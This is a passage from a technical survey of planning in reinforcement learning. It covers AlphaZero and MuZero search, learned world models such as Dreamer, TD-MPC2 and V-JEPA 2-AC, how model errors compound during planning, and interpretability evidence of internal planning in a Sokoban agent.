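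The probabilities may also steer the search away from actions whose values are poorly estimated. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches with a model it has learned. When the researchers replaced its MCTS with a breadth-first search, which tries every move without using the probabilities, performance collapsed. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, trying each action once and choosing the one with the highest estimated value worked much worse than using the network's policy with no search at all. This happened even when the search used the puzzle's real simulator, so errors in the learned model were not the cause. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value estimates were unreliable for actions the agent seldom took. A search that considers every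 action is likely to act on one of these errors.

### Lookahead as a Newton step

*Lessons from AlphaZero for Optimal, Model Predictive, and Adaptive Control* (Dimitri Bertsekas, 2022) offers a mathematical explanation of why lookahead adds so much to a trained network. Bertsekas distinguishes *off-line training*, which produces a stored value function, from *on-line play*, which looks ahead from the current state and uses the stored values where the lookahead ends. Model predictive control has the same structure if the controller adds an estimated cost at its horizon. Bertsekas's central point is that on-line play amounts to a step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation, starting from the stored values.

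Newton's method solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent at the current guess and solving the simpler equation that results. Take the state W from the discussion of value iteration, where staying gives a reward of 1 and leads back to W. Suppose the agent can also quit, which gives 5 and ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bellman equation is

V = max(1 + 0.9V, 5)

and its solution is 10, the value of staying forever.

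Suppose training has produced an estimate of 6, which is far too low. The agent looks one step ahead and compares 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 for staying with 5 for quitting, so it stays. It makes the same comparison at every step, so it stays forever, which is worth 10. A backup would only raise the estimate from 6 to 6.4, but an agent that acts on the lookahead already does as well as possible.

Newton's method gives the same result. The right-hand side of the equation is 5 when V is below about 4.44 and 1 + 0.9V above that. At V = 6, the tangent is the line 1 + 0.9V, and solving V = 1 + 0.9V gives 10. In general, the tangent at the stored values gives the Bellman equation for the policy that lookahead selects, so solving that equation gives the policy's value.

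The Newton step can also fail. With an estimate of 4, staying looks worth 4.6, so the agent quits and gets 5. Looking two steps ahead fixes this because the first backup raises the estimate from 4 to 5. Staying then looks worth 5.5, so the agent stays. Longer lookahead consists of ordinary value iteration followed by a Newton step. Better training and deeper search can both bring the starting point close enough to the solution for the Newton step to work well.

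This account helps explain how a program can play much better than its stored estimates suggest, but it fits AlphaZero only loosely. It assumes a lookahead that considers every action, whereas PUCT neglects most of them. It also works best with a single decision-maker. In a two-player game, the Bellman equation alternates between maxima and minima, so Newton's method may fail to converge.

### What search adds during play

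Researchers can measure the value of search during play by switching it off in a trained program. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues did this with AlphaGo Zero in a tournament with five seconds per move. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. Each 400 points of Elo multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the gap, taken literally, means that the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and had a rating of 3,144.

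*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that the network in KataGo, an open-source Go program that uses AlphaZero's methods, plays at the level of a weak professional without search. Eight simulations per move add about 325 rating points, and 512 add about 1,762, which makes the program far stronger than any human. Networks of different strengths gained similar amounts from extra search, so better training did not make search less useful.

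The gaps in chess are smaller. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on it, with and without search. The table gives the results alongside those for Go. Ratings are comparable only within each game's tournament, and frequent draws between strong chess players narrow the gaps between chess ratings.

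| Program | Policy alone | Best move by value alone | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | – | 5,185 |
| KataGo (Go, 512 simulations) | about 2,738 | – | about 4,500 |
| AlphaZero (chess, 400 simulations) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess, 400 simulations) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The programs that used only values still looked one move ahead, because they used the rules to generate the position after each legal move. That step added 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela.

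### What search adds during training

All these networks had learned from search, so switching it off afterwards shows only what search adds during play. Hamrick and colleagues separated the roles of search by training variants of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. The variants used search to produce training targets, to choose actions during training, or to choose actions in the final test. Where a variant didn't use search, it chose actions with the network's policy and produced targets with a one-step lookahead. The scores below are medians, scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

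| Search for training targets | Search to act in training | Search to act in the test | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Search during training accounts for most of the improvement. It gives the network better moves to imitate and leads the agent to more useful states. Once the network had learned from both, searching at test time added less than ten points. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator and allowing up to 625 simulations added only about two more points.

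The medians do not show that search at test time was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, but helped little elsewhere. The Go result is consistent with the large gaps for AlphaGo Zero and KataGo. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning. Even in Go, though, the network learned a reasonably good policy from searches only two moves deep during training.

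*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) later tested whether a Go program needs search in training at all. Its program, QZero, learned through self-play, with a form of Q-learning that uses experience replay. For a move that does not end the game, the target is minus the value of the next position to the opponent, so each update looks only one move ahead and uses a move that QZero played. Such training can fail at the start, when the targets come from a random network, so QZero first learned from the final results of games.

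After five months of training on seven graphics cards, QZero was about as strong as the AlphaGo program DeepMind published in 2016. Liu and Wang describe this as the first demonstration that model-free RL can master Go efficiently. The result shows that a Go program can become strong without learning from search, which the success of AlphaGo's successors had made doubtful. However, AlphaGo Zero was rated about 2,000 points higher than the 2016 program. AlphaGo Zero also trained with far more computation, so the gap doesn't measure how much search helps.

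### Dividing computation between search and learning

Searching longer in training gives better targets but fewer of them. In *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, Moerland, Deichler and colleagues (2020) studied this trade-off by training AlphaGo Zero's algorithm on three control tasks with a perfect model. They fixed the total training time for each task and varied the number of simulations before each action. The best number was 8 for balancing a pole on a cart and 32 for both MountainCar and driving a car to a ball.

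In the driving task, the agent completed 750 episodes with 16 simulations per action, 332 with 32, and 93 with 128. With 128, the policy developed much as it did with 32, but more slowly. With 16, it quickly settled on confident choices that were often poor, probably because the targets were unreliable. Each result is an average of only three runs, so the exact optimum is uncertain, but very short and very long searches both did worse than intermediate ones on every task. Model-free RL uses no search and exhaustive planning searches without limit, so these results favour a mixture of the two.

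A developer also has to decide how much computation to use for training and how much for play. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero networks of different sizes to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 versions from different points in training and played them against each other. On the largest board, Jones tested the networks with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training computation allowed search computation to be cut by a factor of about fifteen with no loss of strength, until the search tree was down to one position.

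Jones had expected search to take much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's later explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. But the developer trains the program once, while the program searches on every move. Suppose training a program takes one unit of computation. Training it with ten times as much takes nine more units and reduces the computation used in play by fourteen-fifteenths. The extra training therefore reduces total computation if the program would otherwise use more than about 9.6 units on play over its lifetime. So a large stored solution is attractive for a program that millions of people will use, and search is attractive for one that has to solve a few hard problems.

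Strength also increased predictably with training. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much computation added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

### Strong chess without search

The extreme case of this exchange is a program that does all its search in advance. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion values and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, to predict the values. To play, the program predicts a value for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest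 one, without generating any later positions.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on the website Lichess. It could not have memorised its moves, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles in which every move of the solution had to be correct.

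The network played worse than the engine it learned from. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2,299, compared with 2,711 for Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per legal move and 2,470 for AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Doubling the network from 136 million to 270 million parameters added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues think closing the gap might take a better architecture or training method, not just a larger network.

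The program plays without search, but everything it learned about good moves came from search. QZero is a stronger test of whether search is necessary, because it had no search to imitate.

Adding search back can still help a network of this kind. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues trained language models on chess, Hex and other games and tried two ways of adding search. In one, an MCTS program used the language model to suggest moves, evaluate positions and work out the position after each move, without a game engine. In the other, the language model wrote a search tree as text before choosing its move. Both methods played better than the same model without search, and the system reached grandmaster level in chess while examining far fewer positions than a conventional engine.

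## What changes when the model has to be learned?

AlphaZero's programmers could give it the exact rules of chess. Nobody can write equally exact rules for how a towel moves when a robot pulls on it, so a planner for such tasks has to learn its model from data. Some of the model's predictions will be wrong, and a planner that relies on them can choose bad actions.

### Two things to learn

An agent can learn its model, its solution or both. In their survey, Moerland and colleagues distinguish three combinations:

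| Combination | Model | Solution | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-based RL with a known model | Given | Learned and stored | AlphaZero |
| Model-based RL with a learned model | Learned | Learned and stored | Dyna-Q |
| Planning over a learned model | Learned | Local and temporary | Embed to Control |

Embed to Control, a 2015 system, learns a model from images and plans over it without storing a policy or value function. It has no global solution, so it falls outside the definition of model-based RL in the survey by Moerland and colleagues, although the survey covers such systems. Many other authors use "model-based RL" for any agent that learns a model. *DreamerNav*, a paper on robot navigation, treats model-based RL as synonymous with *world models*, now a common name for learned models of an environment.

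The simplest way to learn a model is to count how often each action leads to each next state. Suppose an agent in the three-state example has gone right ten times, reaching R seven times and L three times. It estimates the probabilities as 0.7 and 0.3, and planning with these estimates gives Q(S, right) = 7.65, where the true value is 8.1. More trips would reduce the error. When the state space is large, as with camera images, researchers usually train a neural network to predict the next state. Each step provides a complete training example for the model, whereas a value function may need many steps before a reward shows whether an action was good.

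### Learning and planning together in Dyna-Q

Dyna-Q learns a model and a table of Q-values at the same time. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Choose an action in the current state, usually the one with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one.
2. Carry it out and observe the reward and the next state.
3. Apply the Q-learning update to this transition.
4. Record the transition in the model, replacing any earlier record for the same state and action.
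5. Repeat n times: pick a previously visited state and an action already tried there, look up the recorded result, and apply the Q-learning update to it.

Steps 1 to 3 alone are ordinary Q-learning. Step 5 is Q-planning with a learned model, so each real transition improves the Q-values both directly and through the model.

*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* reports a test in a maze with 47 squares, where the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The first run took about 1,700 steps whatever the value of n. After that, the agents improved at very different rates:

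| Planning updates per real step | Episodes to near-optimal behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | about 25 |
| 5 | about 5 |
| 50 | 3 |

The step size and exploration rate had been optimised for the agent without planning, so the comparison did not favour the planners.

In the first run, every agent learns only the last move before the goal, because all the other estimates are still zero. In the second run, the agent without planning can learn only one more move, the move to the square next to the goal. An agent with 50 planning updates keeps updating its estimates for squares from the first run while it is still wandering near the start. These updates spread value backwards from the goal, and by the end of the second run the agent's policy reaches almost back to the start.

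The faster learning requires more computation, since the agent with n = 50 makes 51 updates for each real step. The extra computation is worthwhile when real steps are slow, expensive or dangerous, but not when the environment is a fast simulator.

The maze also suits Dyna-Q's model, which assumes that an action always has the same result. In the three-state example, after a single slip into L, the model would predict that going right leads to L until the agent next went right. With a step size of 0.1, 20 planning updates using that prediction would lower Q(S, right) from 8.1 to about 4.9. A model that counts how often each outcome occurs avoids this problem.

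### Is a store of past experience already a model?

In the maze, an agent with experience replay would do nearly the same thing as Dyna-Q, since both repeat updates from recorded transitions. Moerland and colleagues do not count replay as model-based RL, but they regard a replay buffer as a version of a tabular model that keeps the data instead of summarising it. They call the line between replay and model-based RL thin, citing a 2019 paper by Hado van Hasselt and others.

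With a table of states, replay can match a counting model exactly. If the buffer holds seven transitions to R and three to L, picking one of the ten at random returns R with probability 0.7, and so does sampling from the counting model.

A learned model and a replay buffer behave differently when the agent has to generalise. If almost every camera image is new, the buffer contains one action for each image and no record of what any other action would have done. It also can't be used to trace where a new policy would lead, because the recorded sequence stops being relevant as soon as the policy chooses a different action. A neural network can predict the result of an untried action and then make further predictions from that result. This is the main advantage of a learned model over replay, but also the main source of risk, because nothing in the data directly confirms those predictions.

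### Training a policy inside the model

Dreamer, a series of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and others, uses a learned model for background planning. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model compresses each observation into a short code, called a latent state, and learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also learns to reconstruct the observation from the latent state, which forces the code to keep most of the information in the observation.

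Two more networks learn from simulated experience: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates values. Starting from the latent state of a stored real observation, the actor picks actions and the world model predicts their results for 16 steps. The critic estimates the value of everything after that. Training then makes actions more likely if they led to higher returns than the critic predicted. In the real environment, the agent samples an action from the actor without lookahead. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as moving the computation for planning into training.

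DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and 3D mazes. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), reports that with 200 million frames on each of 57 Atari games, DreamerV3 outperformed MuZero using a fraction of the computation. On 30 tasks in 3D environments, DreamerV3 needed 100 million frames to exceed the scores that two model-free agents had reached with a billion.

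DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human data or a hand-designed series of easier tasks. To do so, an agent must obtain 12 items in order, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Every trained DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed. In a separate test on 14 tasks, learning to reconstruct observations contributed much more to useful latent states than learning to predict rewards and values.

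In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of recorded human *Minecraft* play, without letting it play the game during training. They first trained a world model on the videos, then trained a policy to imitate the players, and then improved the policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model. In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds from recorded data alone. An agent trained only by imitation, starting from a pretrained vision-language model, made the pickaxe in 11%. Imitation starting from the world model did better, and reinforcement learning inside the world model improved the results further.

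A person tested Dreamer 4's world model separately by trying to complete 16 tasks inside it. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, which tended to fill the scene with structures the player had not built. Dreamer 4's model still has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change. The model can learn mostly from videos that don't record the player's actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it achieved at least 85% of the benefit of having them all, on two measures of how closely its videos matched real ones.

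Robotics researchers have adopted the same approach because real trials are slow and can damage equipment. *Imagine-RL* (2026) lists several systems that use simulated experience from a world model to improve policies for turning images and instructions into movements.

### Looking ahead with a stored value function

TD-MPC2 uses its learned model at the moment of decision. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, combined model predictive control with a learned value function. The agent looks for a short sequence of actions that maximises

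r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿQ(zₙ, aₙ)

where the model predicts the rewards and the latent state zₙ after n steps, and Q is the stored value function. The last term matters because a short search otherwise ignores everything beyond its horizon. In the three-state example, a planner that looked one step ahead without it would see a reward of zero for going left and for going right.

To find a good action sequence, the agent samples many candidate sequences, drawing each action from its own bell curve. It scores the candidates with the formula and shifts the curves towards the best candidates. After repeating these steps several times, it carries out only the first action, as usual in model predictive control. A stored policy also supplies some of the candidates, and each search starts from the previous plan. TD-MPC2 thus has the same parts as AlphaZero, but with a learned model in place of the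 game's rules.

TD-MPC2 learns a model that predicts the next latent state, the reward and the value, without reconstructing observations. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily improve control. Using the same settings for all 104 simulated control tasks, TD-MPC2 outperformed DreamerV3 as well as its own predecessor and a standard model-free method. The margin was largest on hard tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run using 38-dimensional actions. On tasks where the agent saw only images, TD-MPC2 did about as well as DreamerV3. It has not been extended to discrete actions such as Atari's button presses.

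The researchers also trained single agents to perform 80 tasks each, using 545 million transitions collected by 240 single-task agents. The average score, out of 100, rose from 16.0 with 1 million parameters to 68.0 with 48 million and 70.6 with 317 million. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but describes its robustness, reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

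One network can also serve as both model and policy. In *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), a network that handles text and images proposes an action, generates a picture of the likely result, and keeps or revises its plan based on that picture before acting. Reinforcement learning then trains the network to recognize when exploring more alternatives is worthwhile.

### Models that predict only rewards and values

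MuZero's model predicts even less than TD-MPC2's. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes MuZero's three learned functions. The first turns an observation into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action, and returns the next latent state and a reward. The third takes a latent state, and returns the state's value and a probability for each action. MuZero runs AlphaZero's search with the second function in place of the rules of the game.

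MuZero trains the functions together by running the model along the actions the agent took in a stretch of real play. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted probabilities with the search's visit shares, and the predicted values with the rewards of the next few steps plus a later value estimate from the search. Latent states don't have to resemble observations, so the model can leave out a moving background that has no effect on the score, whereas a model that reconstructs images would have to reproduce it. MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without being given a simulator to search with, and set records on Atari games.

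The theory behind such models is *value equivalence*. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies if it gives the correct value for each of them, whether or not its states correspond to real ones. In the three-state example, a model could replace L and R with one imaginary state, M, where leaving earns 9. Going right would always lead to M, so Q(S, right) would be 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is correct.

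This equivalence can fail for other policies. Suppose the agent can also "wait" at R, which ends the run with no reward. For a policy that waits at R, going right is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5) = 0.9. If the agent has never waited, the model can't learn this from the agent's data and might still predict 8.1.

He and colleagues found the same weakness in trained MuZero agents. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned, in three environments without randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game *Breakout*. Even for the agent's own policy, the model was accurate only over short horizons, and its errors grew with every added step. The errors were also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the first two environments, models from early in training badly misjudged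 the better policies that the same agents learned later. A search that uses such a model may therefore fail to recognise a better policy.

To see how this affects planning, the researchers replaced MuZero's value network with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend mainly on the model. When the search tried all actions equally, without guidance from the policy, it failed completely in the spacecraft task and *Breakout*, and did much worse in the pole task than a search with the real rules. When the policy guided the search, planning improved on the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though by less than planning with the real rules. It gave no improvement in *Breakout*.

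In MuZero, the policy therefore both saves computation and steers the search towards actions for which the model is accurate. In experiments by Hamrick and colleagues, unguided search failed even with a real simulator, which suggests that the policy also steers the search away from unreliable value estimates. Jinke He and colleagues speculate that much of MuZero's success comes from the richer representation its network gains by learning a model, and less from finding better policies by planning. They tested three small environments and do not extend the conclusion to variants that train the model with additional objectives.

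### Planning towards a picture

V-JEPA 2-AC, a system from Meta, stores neither a policy nor a value function. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict hidden parts of a clip. The network predicts learned features of the hidden parts, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. The researchers then kept this network fixed and trained a second one, with 300 million parameters, to predict how the features change when a robot arm moves. They trained it on less than 62 hours of robot video, with no rewards and no labels showing which attempts had succeeded.

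A user gives the robot a picture of the goal. The planner samples 800 possible actions, predicts the features each would produce, and measures how far those features are from the features of the goal picture. It refines the candidates ten times, carries out the best action, and then repeats the process. The researchers compared the planner with Octo, a stored policy that imitates recorded robot movements and also accepts goal pictures, in two laboratories whose robots had supplied no training data. Each figure is an average over 20 trials.

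| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The planner took 16 seconds per action, or about five minutes for the 18 actions of a pick-and-place attempt. A planner that used the video-generation model Cosmos took four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task.

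This is planning over a learned model in the survey's sense. The distance between features is a fixed estimate of how far there is to go, like straight-line distance in a route planner, and both can mislead. For example, a robot that has to pick up a cup before moving it may at first make the scene look less like the goal picture. Assran and colleagues therefore supplied two extra pictures of intermediate stages for pick-and-place tasks. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

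A larger successor works without the extra pictures, but less reliably. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of robot actions from 12 types of robot. Given only a picture of the final goal, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at pick-and-place. A stored policy called π0.5, which follows written instructions, achieved 5%, 0% and 53%. The comparison is rough because the two systems were trained differently and received their goals in different forms.

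Other work from late 2026 changes what the model represents or how it learns:

- *Slot-JEPA* (2026) represents a scene as separate objects. It succeeded in 86.1% of a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of Meta's model.
- *Two Actions from One State* (2026) trains a model on the results of different actions from the same starting point, which is the information that reversible access provides. Planning with this model succeeded in 94% of attempts at pushing a block into place. The best of three stored policies managed 74% on that task, but it roughly matched the planner on two others.

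### Why errors grow, and why planners find them

To predict several steps ahead, a model has to use its own predictions as input. Suppose each step adds 1 cm of error to a cart's predicted position, always in the same direction. After 50 steps, the prediction is off by 50 cm. If the system is unstable and existing error also grows by 10% per step, the prediction is off by more than 11 metres. The predicted states also become less like the training data, so later predictions tend to be worse.

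*Skill-JEPA* (2026) tested planning with three learned models on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Planning with single movements could reach goals one cell away but succeeded at most 1% of the time at two cells. Planning with learned "skills", each representing a series of movements, raised success at one cell to 71–90% and reached goals four cells away in 3–11% of attempts. Using skills reduces both the size of the search and the number of predictions chained together, so the result does not isolate the effect of compounding errors.

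Planning makes model errors more harmful because it favors actions whose values the model overestimates. Suppose S in the three-state example had 100 extra actions, each actually worth 4.5, and the model's estimates of them had independent errors of about 1.5. The highest estimate would average about 8.3. Going right is worth 8.1, so even if the model estimates that value exactly, the planner will often choose an action worth 4.5. Searching more thoroughly makes this worse. With 10,000 such actions, the highest estimate would average about 10.3.

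An agent that keeps learning in the real environment can recover from this kind of mistake. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* points out that an overly optimistic model leads the agent to try the overrated action, and the agent corrects the model when the result is worse than predicted. An agent that learns only from recordings gets no such correction, and a policy trained inside a fixed model can learn to exploit the model's errors. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits.

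Short simulations are the most common remedy. DreamerV3 simulates only 16 steps, starting from a real observation, while V-JEPA 2-AC simulates one action ahead and then observes the real scene again. The shorter the simulation, the more the agent depends on its estimate of what comes afterwards, which can also be wrong. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent adjust the number of simulated steps to the task and its progress so far.

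Researchers can also train the model on its own predictions, so that it learns to stay accurate when its input is slightly wrong. Zholus and colleagues tested this on a task where a robot arm had to reach around an obstacle. When training included simulations of only two steps, larger models were not reliably better, and one with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. When the researchers used sharper images and extended the simulations to ten steps in the last phase of training, performance rose steadily with training computation. With models below 300 million parameters, the arm still got stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle. Dreamer 4 similarly adds a little noise to past frames so that the model tolerates small flaws in the frames it has generated.

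Another precaution is to keep the agent close to its data. During training inside the world model, Dreamer 4 is penalized for straying from the policy that imitates human players. Hafner and colleagues also trained the world model's predictions on an unfiltered sample of play, because a sample selected for success would have made the simulated futures too optimistic. V-JEPA 2-AC limits its search to movements of up to about 13 cm, since larger ones are rare in its training data. Such limits also stop the agent from finding good strategies that nobody has recorded.

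An *ensemble*, a set of networks trained on the same data, can show where the data are sparse. The networks' predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones, so a planner can lower an action's score when the predictions differ. TD-MPC2 trains an ensemble of five value functions and computes its training targets from the lower estimate of two picked at random. In the example with 100 extra actions, using the lower of two independent estimates for each action would reduce the highest estimate to about 6.6 on average, so the agent would usually go right. Real ensembles give less protection, because networks that learn from the same data share some of their mistakes.

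Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed planning backwards, according to He and colleagues. A forward model may predict a state that cannot occur, and the agent then uses that state's value to update the value of a real state. A backward model predicts which earlier states could have led to the current one. If it predicts an impossible state, the agent updates a value it will never use, which wastes computation but does less harm.

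The remaining option is to collect new data from the states the current policy visits. World-VLA-Loop, a system for training robot policies, alternates between improving the policy inside a world model and retraining the world model on data from the improved policy. This lets real experience correct the model, as it does at every step in Dyna-Q, but the robot has to make real attempts again.

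## Can a network trained without a planner plan internally?

The two tests classify an algorithm by the parts its designers gave it. But a large network does a lot of computation between receiving a state and producing an action, and neither test examines that computation. The network could be applying learned reactions, or it could be working through possible future actions. In the second case, an agent classified as model-free would be doing decision-time planning internally.

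### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, looked for planning in an agent's behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better when it has more time to compute. They tested for these abilities on Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

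Guez and colleagues' agent, DRC, is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The memory is a grid that matches the layout of the board. The best version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. They trained it with an ordinary model-free method, and its design includes no search tree or simulator. After a billion steps, it solved 99% of test levels, compared with 84% for I2A, an agent with a built-in way to simulate the future.

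Researchers tested the effect of extra computation by making the trained agent wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level, while the network kept running and the board stayed the same. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by about five percentage points. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve.

A fixed table of reactions would give the same answer however long the agent waited, so the improvement with extra time counts against that explanation. It does not show that the network uses the time to plan, because learned rules of thumb that need several rounds of computation to reach an answer could also produce the improvement.

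### Reading and editing the plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a DRC agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

Bush and colleagues began with *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while running. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. Because a probe can sometimes compute the answer itself, they trained others on the raw board for comparison. These did far worse, which means the network had already done most of the computation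 needed for the predictions.

Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the predictions became steadily more accurate.

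Information can be present in a network without affecting what it does, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. To change its plan, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its weights for the desired direction to the activations at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

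| Edited plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random edits of similar size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

The random edits make it unlikely that the agent changed course merely because its activations were disturbed. The plans also appeared at about the same point in training as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which a better plan replaced a bad one.

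*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test, on standard levels that a greedy player cannot solve. A probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the network to redirect a box worked in 49% of cases, or 82% if success meant redirecting the box in at least one direction that did not obviously ruin the level. After a single edit towards a worse plan, the agent usually found and followed a better one.

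Near the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The evidence suggests that circling gives the agent time to plan, rather than being a flaw that training failed to remove. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. Letting the agent wait for six steps without penalty removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with an equal number of waiting steps, the agent then followed the same path as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in most levels.

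### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

A network can have a plan without having searched for one. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. In 2024, they found no sign that the network assigned a value to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in this sense.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The memory has 32 numbers per square in each of its three layers. Many of these stand for a direction, so that a high value for "right" at some square means that a box there will go right. The mechanism works roughly as follows:

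1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. On each pass, fixed weights extend these marks by a square or so, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Other weights allow a route to turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

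Suppose a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appear in the network's memory at first, but within a couple of steps one suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

To check whether the plan depends on these directional signals, they erased what the network had stored in them on the previous step. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6 points, compared with 10.5 points when they erased the rest of the memory. Erasing a random set of directional signals the same size as the rest of the memory still lowered the share by 41.3 points, so the number of signals erased doesn't fully explain the difference. They also multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which let a network trained on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 level.

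The competition between routes is close to search, but the network does not seem to calculate each route's value. Every step carried a penalty in training, yet the signals do not weaken along a longer route. Short routes tend to win because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

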